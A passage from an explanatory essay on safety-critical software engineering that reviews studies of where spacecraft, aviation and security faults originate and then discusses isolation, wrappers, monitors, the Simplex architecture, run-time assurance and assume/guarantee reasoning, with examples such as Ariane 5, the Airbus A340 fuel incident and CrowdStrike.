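Lutz and Inés Carmen Mikulski later studied problems that appeared after launch. In *Operational anomalies as a cause of safety-critical requirements evolution* (2003), they examined 189 critical anomaly reports from seven spacecraft, including the Mars Climate Orbiter and the Mars Polar Lander. Operators file these reports whenever a system does something they did not expect, so a report does not always mean the software has a defect.

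Only 44 of the 189 led to changes in the software on board:

| Change to the flight software | Reports |
|---|---|
| Code only | 15 |
| New requirement | 11 |
| Design logic | 9 |
| Other or unclassified | 9 |

In flight, changes to code alone outnumbered changes to requirements. Some of the 15 code-only changes only adjusted a filter or the length of a timeout, rather than correcting a mistake.

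Lutz and Mikulski were surprised that all 11 requirements changes added a new requirement and none corrected an existing one. Seven dealt with rare events, such as a cloud of debris that kept a spacecraft from determining its position. The other four made the software compensate for hardware problems, such as a solar panel that had not opened properly. Lutz and Mikulski thought thorough hazard analysis would help to some extent, but found it hard to see how better requirements work before launch could have prevented these changes.

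They also suggested that requirements problems were less prominent than in the 1993 study because system testing may have been finding most of them before launch.

In a fuller analysis, *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski classified 199 reports from the same seven spacecraft by what triggered the problem and what people changed in response. The most common trigger, at 35%, was difficulty in accessing or delivering data, which they had expected to cause inconvenience, not critical anomalies. They were also surprised that routine configuration mistakes, such as missing files and wrong versions, could be critical. Only 18% of the anomalies happened during a critical phase such as launch or landing.

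At least 20 of the reports in the 35% group concerned problems receiving the spacecraft's signals on Earth. A weak or distorted radio signal is quite different from one program misunderstanding another's data. So although data has to cross boundaries, the 35% is weaker evidence than it may seem that isolation misses the main source of trouble.

The most common remedy was changing procedures or documents (31%), ahead of changing ground software (23%) or spacecraft software (22%). In 41 cases, the operators needed a new or updated procedure, and in another 17 they had not used one that already existed. Eight reports described software that worked correctly but surprised its operators.

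Lutz and Mikulski remarked on the lack of coding defects. The 15 code-only changes from the earlier paper are 8% of all 189 critical reports, but 34% of the reports that led to a change in flight software. The 34% figure is more relevant to software faults, and it is not especially low.

Two more of their papers used a narrower category, requirements discovery, which covers new requirements, newly noticed interactions between requirements, and cases where testers or operators misunderstood what the software was supposed to do. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski placed 65 of 326 anomalies (20%) from tests of two Mars rovers in this category, and 25 of the 189 critical anomalies in flight (13%). With more test reports, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) found in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that 46 of the 218 anomalies fixed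 in the rovers' flight software (21%) involved missing requirements. Many came from subtle dependencies between components, such as the software having to wait for a motor to finish its first move.

These figures are far below the majority that the 1993 study attributed to requirements and interfaces. Part of the difference comes from the definition, because requirements discovery excludes cases where a programmer misread a correct requirement.

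### Other industries and catalogues

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the primary causes as percentages, from which the number of incidents follows:

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
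| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification was the largest cause, but it accounted for less than half of the incidents. With so few incidents, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%, even if HSE had picked them at random. The analysis covered control systems in general, not just their software. It is also old: HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept it unchanged from the 1995 edition, though HSE considers its lessons still valid. Later changes caused 20% of the incidents, so a system can be safe when it enters service and become unsafe afterwards, like the display in the "flaps extended" example.

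Lorraine Prokop of NASA took a different approach and collected major incidents. Prokop (2023), in *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, sorted the software errors behind them into categories. NASA's summary of the data covers 55 incidents and gives these results:

- The software was much more likely to produce wrong output than to stop producing any.
- Restarting the software did not clear the wrong output.
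- In 40% of the incidents, the problem was code that was not there, because of a missing requirement or capability, or because the software could not handle an unexpected situation.
- Only 18% of the incidents fell within the software discipline itself.

The result about wrong output is the most relevant to isolation, because partitions do not stop wrong values sent over permitted connections. Partitioned systems often respond to a fault by restarting the affected partition, but that would not have helped in these incidents either.

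Smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that interfaces matter. In an article published by NASA (2013), a spacecraft engineer describes a review that identified 130 root causes of software problems. Most came from a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not from coding errors. The engineer adds that software now connects to or controls virtually every part of a spacecraft, so there are more interfaces to misunderstand. In the 1980s, Dewayne Perry and Michael Evangelist sampled errors from a large software system and attributed roughly two-thirds of them to interfaces. However, these included errors at interfaces between modules of the same program, which partitions usually would not separate.

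Some frequently cited figures cover only one kind of error. *AutoReq* (2017), a paper on checking requirements, cites an aerospace project in which 49% of requirements errors were incorrect facts about the world outside the software. The Mars Polar Lander's engineers made this kind of mistake when they took a brief signal from the legs to mean a landing. Because the 49% is a share of requirements errors, it doesn't show how many errors of other kinds the project had.

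Detailed counts of this sort take a lot of work. It Will Never Work in Theory's *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (2022) discusses a 1991 study that traced about 700 errors in four measuring and control products from cause to effect, and asks why such analyses are still not routine. Recent surveys often have other aims. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes a series of expensive or deadly software failures, chosen mainly for teaching. Each had to have well-documented losses and a known root cause, and preferably be recent enough for students to remember. Examples chosen this way cannot show which causes are most common.

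### The effect of earlier checks

Reviews and tests remove some kinds of error more easily than others, so the mix of remaining errors changes as a project goes on. *Persistent Software Errors* points out that developers find obvious mistakes quickly and cheaply, but mistakes that get past the normal checks can kill people.

Suppose developers make 1,000 coding errors and 100 requirements errors. Reviews and tests against the specification remove 99% of the coding errors but only 40% of the requirements errors, because code can pass them while implementing a wrong specification. System testing then removes half of the remaining coding errors and 90% of the remaining requirements errors.

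| Point in the project | Coding errors left | Requirements errors left | Share from requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any checks | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| At the start of system testing | 10 | 60 | 86% |
| At launch | 5 | 6 | 55% |

With these invented numbers, a researcher would conclude that requirements were a minor problem, the dominant problem or about half the problem, depending on when they counted. The fall in the last row is the kind of change Lutz and Mikulski suggested when they compared testing with flight.

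The method of checking matters too. Lutz and Ampo (1994), in *Experience Report*, translated about 85 pages of requirements for the Cassini spacecraft's fault-protection software into mathematical logic and tried to prove that they had certain properties. They found 37 issues:

| Issue | Number |
|---|---|
| Undocumented assumptions | 11 |
| Inadequate requirements for unusual or boundary cases | 10 |
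| Inconsistent requirements, or ones they could not trace to a higher level | 9 |
| Imprecise terms | 6 |
| Logical errors | 1 |

The researchers could not have found coding errors, because they studied requirements for software still under development. The undocumented assumptions they found often concerned interfaces. Nearly all were true at the time, but a later change could have made them false without anyone noticing.

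Isolation has to deal only with the faults that remain in service, so for the critical software itself, it does not matter how many coding errors the developers made and then fixed. But designers use partitions mainly to protect critical software from less critical neighbours, which have been checked less. If the checks in the example removed only 95% of the coding errors, 50 would remain at the start of system testing, and the share of faults that came from requirements would fall from 86% to 55%. The spacecraft studies concentrate on critical problems in carefully tested systems, so they are a poor guide to the faults in a Level C program that shares a processor with a Level A one.

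### How hindsight affects the categories

In hindsight, an analyst can classify almost any fault as a requirements fault, because somebody can nearly always write a requirement that would have ruled it out. Three of the seven rare events that led to new requirements in flight were overflows. In one, both units in a redundant pair failed, a message queue overflowed and the computer restarted. Lutz and Mikulski counted this as a missing requirement to handle a rare event. Another analyst could reasonably call it a coding error, because the program did not respond properly when the queue was full.

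The CrowdStrike crash, in which Falcon's code tried to read a 21st input from a list of 20, can also be accurately described in three ways. In Lutz's scheme, the missing length check could be an operating fault. Somebody comparing the file format with the code would call the mismatch an interface fault, and a security researcher would call the crash a memory-safety error.

Researchers also adapt their categories to the project. *Building a Requirement Fault Taxonomy* describes how a NASA team examined requirement faults in six systems, including the International Space Station, and developed a process for tailoring fault categories to each class of project. Tailoring the categories probably makes the results more useful to the project, but it makes them harder to compare with results from elsewhere.

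In the spacecraft reports, Lutz and Mikulski found some anomalies with more than one equally important trigger, including chains of events in which the last event was harmless by itself. They warned that recording only the most recent trigger could hide the dependencies an analyst most needs to see. The underlying reports may also be incomplete. Leveson found that several reports on spacecraft accidents had implicated the software without investigating its development, which leaves an analyst to guess whether the programmers misunderstood a requirement or made a slip.

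### Where a fault starts and how it spreads

Even perfect data on origins would not show how many faults isolation can contain, because a fault's origin does not determine how it reaches other components. In the running example, both coding errors and requirements errors can spread either way:

| Origin | Spreads by a route the partition blocks | Spreads by the intended connection |
|---|---|---|
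| Coding error | A wrong address makes the weight function write to the flight-control function's memory | A wrong sign makes it report 90 tonnes instead of 190 |
| Requirements error | The specification allows for 50 cargo entries, the aircraft carries 60, and the program writes the last ten into its neighbour's memory | The specification lets the estimate freeze while the crew dumps fuel |

The argument from fault origins to the limits of isolation assumes that most faults belong in the top left or bottom right of this table. Many probably do, since a misunderstanding about what data means will usually spread through that data. But a partition can't contain a coding error that produces a wrong number any more than it can contain a bad requirement. The origin studies understate the limits of isolation if such coding errors are common, and overstate them if many requirements errors end in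 overflows or endless loops, which a partition can contain.

Any list of accidents is also biased against isolation, because it omits the faults that isolation contained. When a partition blocks a stray write, the result may be just an entry in a maintenance log. The spacecraft reports are less biased because they include near misses. In six of them, the spacecraft had switched to a safe mode or its fault protection had responded. Aircraft manufacturers could in principle count blocked writes and overrun time slots in the same way.

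### Memory errors in security

The case for isolation looks much stronger in security data. A memory-safety error lets a program read or write memory it should not, for example past the end of a list. In 2019, Microsoft reported that these errors accounted for about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year. In 2020, Google reported about the same share for serious flaws in its Chrome browser. Most of these errors occur in programs written in C or C++, which do not automatically check every memory access.

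The share has fallen sharply where developers have changed languages. On Google's Android operating system, memory-safety errors made up 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of these errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other kinds of flaws increased. Google attributes the decline mainly to writing new code in languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory errors. The often-quoted 70% is out of date for Android, though much older C and C++ code remains in use elsewhere.

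Security flaws differ from the spacecraft faults partly because attackers search for them. An overflow that needs 60 cargo entries may never happen by accident if the aircraft never carries that many items, but an attacker can send 60 entries. Memory errors also tend to receive higher severity ratings, because an attacker who can overwrite memory can often take over the whole program. Critical flight software tends to use memory in simpler, more predictable ways than a web browser does, which leaves fewer opportunities for such errors.

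Isolation limits what an attacker gains from a memory error. Chrome runs the code that handles web pages in processes with few permissions, so an attacker who takes over one of them usually needs a second flaw to control the computer. In 2018, Simon Biggs, Damon Lee and Gernot Heiser studied critical vulnerabilities in Linux, where most of the operating system runs without internal barriers. They judged that if the system had consisted of isolated components on a small, mathematically verified kernel, 40% of the vulnerabilities would have disappeared and almost all the others would no longer have been critical. These numbers may be optimistic, because the design was hypothetical and Heiser helped to create the kernel they had in mind.

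Biggs, Lee and Heiser were right to consider how isolation would have affected each flaw instead of inferring this from the flaw's origin. A similar study of safety-related faults would record both where each fault began and how its effects spread. It would also need to cover the less critical software that partitions are supposed to contain, and the faults that the partitions had already stopped. The existing studies justify putting a lot of effort into requirements and interfaces, especially late in a project, but they cannot establish what percentage of dangerous faults isolation misses.

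## Controlling the interactions that must remain

Isolating components leaves dangerous connections open, but there is still an argument for doing it first. Isolation reduces the ways components can affect each other to a list of known connections, and engineers can then work on each one. Rushby's 2011 research programme follows this order, and it also includes limiting what crosses the remaining connections before verifying them. Engineers can also redesign the system so that its parts depend on each other less.

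### Wrappers and monitors

A wrapper is software around a component that blocks inputs or outputs the component's job does not require. The checker suggested earlier for the weight function, which rejects impossible weights, is a wrapper. A monitor tracks the behaviour of a component or the whole system and triggers a safe response when that behaviour goes outside acceptable limits.

Wrappers and monitors can both turn a malfunction into a loss of function. If the checker rejects a weight of 90 tonnes, the flight-control function has no new weight, which is usually easier to handle than a wrong one. Rushby notes that systems with many layers of redundancy often cope very well when a part stops cleanly, but less well when it misbehaves. The A330's sensor units misbehaved instead of stopping. He adds that wrappers and monitors make failures rarer or less severe but do not eliminate them.

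### The Simplex architecture

Stopping a faulty component is often not enough, because something still has to do its job. The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one that can take over.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have verified a slow one but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast program safely:

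1. They run the programs in separate virtual machines, so that the fast one cannot corrupt the slow one.
2. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any.
3. When the fast program finishes, the verified program checks that the list is in order.
4. If the list is out of order, or a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the items.

Checking takes much less computation than sorting. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while a simple sorting method such as bubble sort may take 499,500. The restriction in the second step matters as much as the check, because without it a faulty program could return an ordered list of the wrong items.

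Flight control is harder, because there may be no way to test whether an elevator command is correct. Sha suggests checking instead whether the simple controller could still stabilise the aircraft after the command. If it might not be able to, the system rejects the command. Otherwise, the system carries it out, even though it may not be correct.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Boeing developed a sophisticated normal controller for it, but based the secondary controller on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. Sha says the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

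Simplex depends on isolation to keep the complex controller from corrupting the simple one or using up its processor time, the two things partitioning prevents. In the running example, the complex controller would be the flight-control function's usual calculation, which uses the weight. The simple controller would use the cruder settings that are safe at any weight.

### Run-time assurance

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an industry standard written mainly for unmanned aircraft, divides it into four verified parts. An input manager checks incoming data, and a safety monitor looks for dangerous behaviour. A recovery function keeps the aircraft safe, and a switch gives control to either the complex function or the recovery function.

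ASTM's example is automatic ground collision avoidance, which the US Air Force has installed on F-16s. Here the unverified component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The pilot stays in control until a crash is imminent. An autopilot then flies a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

The takeover has to happen early enough for the aircraft to recover. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second, and the system needs 1.5 seconds to detect the danger and start pulling up. The pull-up reduces the rate of descent by 20 metres per second every second. The aircraft loses 75 metres during the delay and 50² / (2 × 20) = 62.5 metres during the pull-up, so the system must act at least 138 metres above the ground. Each extra second of delay adds 50 metres. A larger margin is safer, but it will interrupt pilots who are flying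 low on purpose. ASTM therefore tells designers to define an acceptable rate of false alarms. They should also prevent "chattering", where control switches rapidly back and forth.

Designers must also work out where the protection applies. If *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are the sets of conditions in which each recovery function works, and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on are those in which each monitor works, the system is covered in

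(*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …)

If a system's only monitor works above 150 knots and its only recovery function works below 300, the system is protected only between 150 and 300 knots. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the standard's revision, that designers must fill any gaps with new monitors and recovery functions or ban operation there. An airliner that lands at 140 knots would need another monitor for landing.

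The four parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise need, so the approach saves money only if they are much simpler than that function. They often can be, because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, the safe controller does not have to do everything the advanced one does. A delivery robot's safe controller might only need to stop the robot. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the approach to save money and time, partly because developers could update the complex function with less recertification, but they give no figures.

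### Recent results

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that Simplex can work, although the results come mostly from robots and other autonomous vehicles. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) report in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that Simplex kept mobile robots safe despite deliberately introduced faults and protected against errors by a controller that had learned by imitation.

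This approach reduces performance somewhat. Jäger and colleagues explain that the complex controller may act only in the region where engineers can show that the safe controller could recover. If the engineers calculate this safe region too cautiously, the safe controller will take over unnecessarily. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by providing several safe controllers and calculating the safe region while the robot is running.

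*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another way to avoid unnecessary takeovers, in which the safe controller sends some information to the complex one. Biba's strict policy would allow this, because the information flows from the more trusted component to the less trusted one.

Another drawback is that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes. The rule may also miss some hazards. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most such systems for vehicles focus on immediate dangers such as collisions. They do not check whether a high-level command would leave the vehicle unable to finish its journey or avoid a restricted area.

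There are few measurements of how much these controls reduce performance. AgentCap, the wrapper for language-model agents described earlier, reduced the share of tasks completed by 2 to 7 percentage points when there were no attacks. In aviation, *GURU* (2026) reports that engineers have extended run-time assurance to flight control and spacecraft, while the industry's process standard for machine-learning components is still in development.

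### When the monitor or the shutdown is the problem

A monitor can miss an error if it uses the same wrong data as the function it checks. Suppose the weight function reports 150 tonnes for an aircraft that weighs 190. A monitor that recalculates the elevator command from that figure will approve it. The monitor of pitch response suggested earlier is more likely to catch the error, because the response depends on the aircraft's real weight.

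ASTM requires the input manager to check that data are consistent, but false data can be consistent, as the readings from the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa flight were. The Certification Management Team therefore considers it crucial that no single development error can affect both a function and its monitor, including the monitor's response. It also expects manufacturers to state which errors and phases of flight each monitor covers.

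A correct alarm does not help if another component blocks it. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran low on fuel in the tanks that fed its engines, although other tanks had plenty. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system blocked its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them still counted as working, even though it could not send commands to the pumps. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

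Shutting down can also be the most dangerous response. Lions wrote that the decision to stop the processor in Ariane 5's inertial unit "finally proved fatal". The unit could not restart in flight because recalculating the rocket's orientation would have been too difficult. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, where the backup would probably still work, but in this case both units were working until the software shut them down.

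A clean loss of function is therefore safe only if the system can do without the function or get it from another source. Sha's example of a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine is an easier case because, although the patient is a component nobody can verify, refusing a dose is usually much less dangerous than giving too much.

Wrappers or monitors with suitable limits could plausibly have stopped the repeated MCAS movements, the Mars Polar Lander's early engine shutdown, the CrowdStrike crashes and, if Barr's theory is right, the open throttle in the Toyota case.

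### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers can also try to prove that an interaction is safe by writing down what each component needs and what it provides. In assume/guarantee reasoning, they show that component A guarantees property *p* if its environment provides property *q*, and that component B guarantees *q* if its environment provides *p*. When they connect A and B, each becomes part of the other's environment, and they would like to conclude that the system has both properties.

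The feedback loop through the fuel tanks described earlier has this form:

- The flight-control function keeps the pitch within 10° (*p*), provided that the reported weight is accurate to half a tonne (*q*).
- The weight function keeps the weight accurate to half a tonne (*q*), provided that the pitch stays within 10° (*p*), because the fuel gauges are unreliable at steeper angles.

Both statements could be true of an aircraft pitched up at 20° with a weight estimate off by 10 tonnes, since neither function has what it needs. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, warns that the reasoning is circular and may be unsound. The standard remedy is to argue forwards in time. Engineers show that *p* and *q* both hold at the start, then that if *q* has held up to one step, *p* will hold at the next, and the same with *p* and *q* swapped. Neither property can then be the first to fail, so both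 always hold.

This works for guarantees that something bad never happens, but not always for guarantees that something good eventually will. For example, if two components each guarantee to send a message after receiving one from the other, both can wait forever without breaking their guarantees.

Developers who work separately are also unlikely to choose assumptions and guarantees that fit together. Rushby suggests designing one component, calculating the least it needs from its environment, and checking that the other component provides it.

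Certification also has to cover what happens when a component fails. Rushby proposes giving each component a series of guarantees, from normal operation down to increasingly degraded behaviour:

| Level | Weight function guarantees | Flight-control function guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | A weight accurate to half a tonne | Normal handling |
| 1 (degraded) | A signal that it has no reliable weight | Safe but cruder handling |

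If a component's own faults are no worse than level 1 and its neighbours deliver level 1 or better, it must also deliver level 1 or better. This prevents a "domino effect", in which each component's degraded behaviour makes the next degrade further. It again requires partitioning, because a component's guarantee is unreliable if a neighbour can overwrite the component's memory.

The method covers only the interactions that somebody includes. Rushby concludes from Concorde's tyres that engineers cannot certify components separately in the most general case, because hazards can spread outside the normal interfaces. He thinks separate certification may be possible for software on partitioned computers, where faults have fewer ways to spread.

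Writing down assumptions could plausibly have exposed the "flaps extended" change, CrowdStrike's missing input and the overflow on Ariane 5. Lions thought a mandatory statement of the inertial units' operating limits would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.

### The self-checking pair

Software can help engineers find assumptions they have missed, as it did for the self-checking pair mentioned earlier. In Rushby's model of the pair, a distributor sends an input *x* to both processors, each calculates *f*(*x*), and a checker compares the results.

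Rushby used a model checker, a program that searches a design's possible behaviours, to look for cases where the pair gave a wrong answer without raising an alarm. Each time it found one, he added an assumption that ruled the case out and searched again. The table shows how each of the four assumptions could fail if *f* rounds a weight to the nearest 10 tonnes and the correct input is 190.

| What goes wrong | Results compared | Protection |
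|---|---|---|
| Both processors are faulty and make the same error | 150 and 150 | Two simultaneous faults are unlikely |
| The distributor sends 151 to one processor and 149 to the other | 150 and 150 | Compare the inputs too |
| The distributor sends 190 to a faulty processor and 150 to a healthy one | 150 and 150 | Two simultaneous faults are unlikely |
| The distributor sends 150 to both | 150 and 150 | None within the pair |

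The distributor may be as simple as a soldered joint between two wires. If the joint weakens the signal, one processor may read it as a 1 and the other as a 0.

The case with inputs of 151 and 149 is easy to miss. Engineers often analyse an abstract design using a simple calculation such as *f*(*x*) = *x* + 1, which always gives different results for different inputs. Rushby's model checker left *f* unspecified, so it could cover calculations that give the same result for two different inputs. His solution was to have each processor pass its input to the checker along with its result, so that the checker would detect the difference between 151 and 149 and raise the alarm.

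Rushby left the last case in the table, where both processors receive 150, to whoever uses the pair.

The search could not find mistakes in *f* itself, because Rushby identified wrong answers by comparing them with those of an ideal processor that performed the same calculation without hardware faults. If the calculation froze the weight during a fuel dump, the ideal processor would freeze it too.

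### Reducing the need to interact

Removing an interaction is more reliable than guarding it. The Ariane 5 board's first recommendation, as ESA lists it, was to switch off the alignment function at lift-off and run only the software needed in flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, leaving the function running let engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly, a feature they used once, in 1989.

Designers can also keep one component from controlling when another runs. Suppose the weight function waited for the flight-control function to acknowledge each weight. If the flight-control function stopped responding, the weight function would stop too, and the cockpit display would no longer receive the weight. Rushby recommends that the sender keep sending without waiting for acknowledgments, and that the receiver be able to work without recent data.

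NATS's message system kept resending the same flight plan until the flight-planning software confirmed it. Sending each plan only once would have avoided this loop but might have lost valid plans. Limiting the number of attempts would have been a reasonable compromise.

Designers can make the remaining interactions less urgent by building in more time. In the earlier example, a weight value was usable for only 15 seconds during a fuel dump because the flight-control function could tolerate an error of half a tonne. If designers make the function tolerate 5 tonnes, the value is usable for two and a half minutes, which gives the crew time to notice a problem, though the aircraft may handle slightly less well.

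Simpler functions need fewer inputs and are easier to check. However, the Certification Management Team wants manufacturers to demonstrate simplicity with tests and analysis that cover all foreseeable conditions.

Reducing interactions would plausibly have prevented the loss of Ariane 5, the flap retraction at Johannesburg and the repeated shutdowns at NATS.

### When separation does harm

Designers can also separate functions that should work together, as they did with the autothrottle and the autopilot. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 100 metres per second with just enough thrust to balance drag. If the autopilot raises the nose and the aircraft climbs 50 metres without extra thrust, it slows to about 95 metres per second. When the autothrottle adds thrust to restore the speed, it disturbs the flight path, and the autopilot has to correct the pitch again.

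Lambregts, quoted by Rushby, says that newer aircraft reduced this problem to an acceptable level in cruise, but only after very difficult and costly development. Engineers made the autothrottle respond more gently and added corrections for turbulence and changes in the wind.

They also added new autopilot modes, including flight level change, which first appeared on the Boeing 757 and 767. According to Lambregts, this mode's logic relied on assumptions that were valid only for certain operations, and in several incidents it did not properly carry out the pilot's command. Rushby doubted that better displays would fix the resulting mode confusion, where pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing. He thought IMA offered the best hope of reorganising the functions.

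Limiting communication between two functions reduces their interaction only if they do not affect each other physically. A cockpit display and the fuel pumps probably need very little communication. Thrust and pitch affect each other through the aircraft's motion whether or not their controllers exchange data, so separating the controllers makes the interaction harder to manage.
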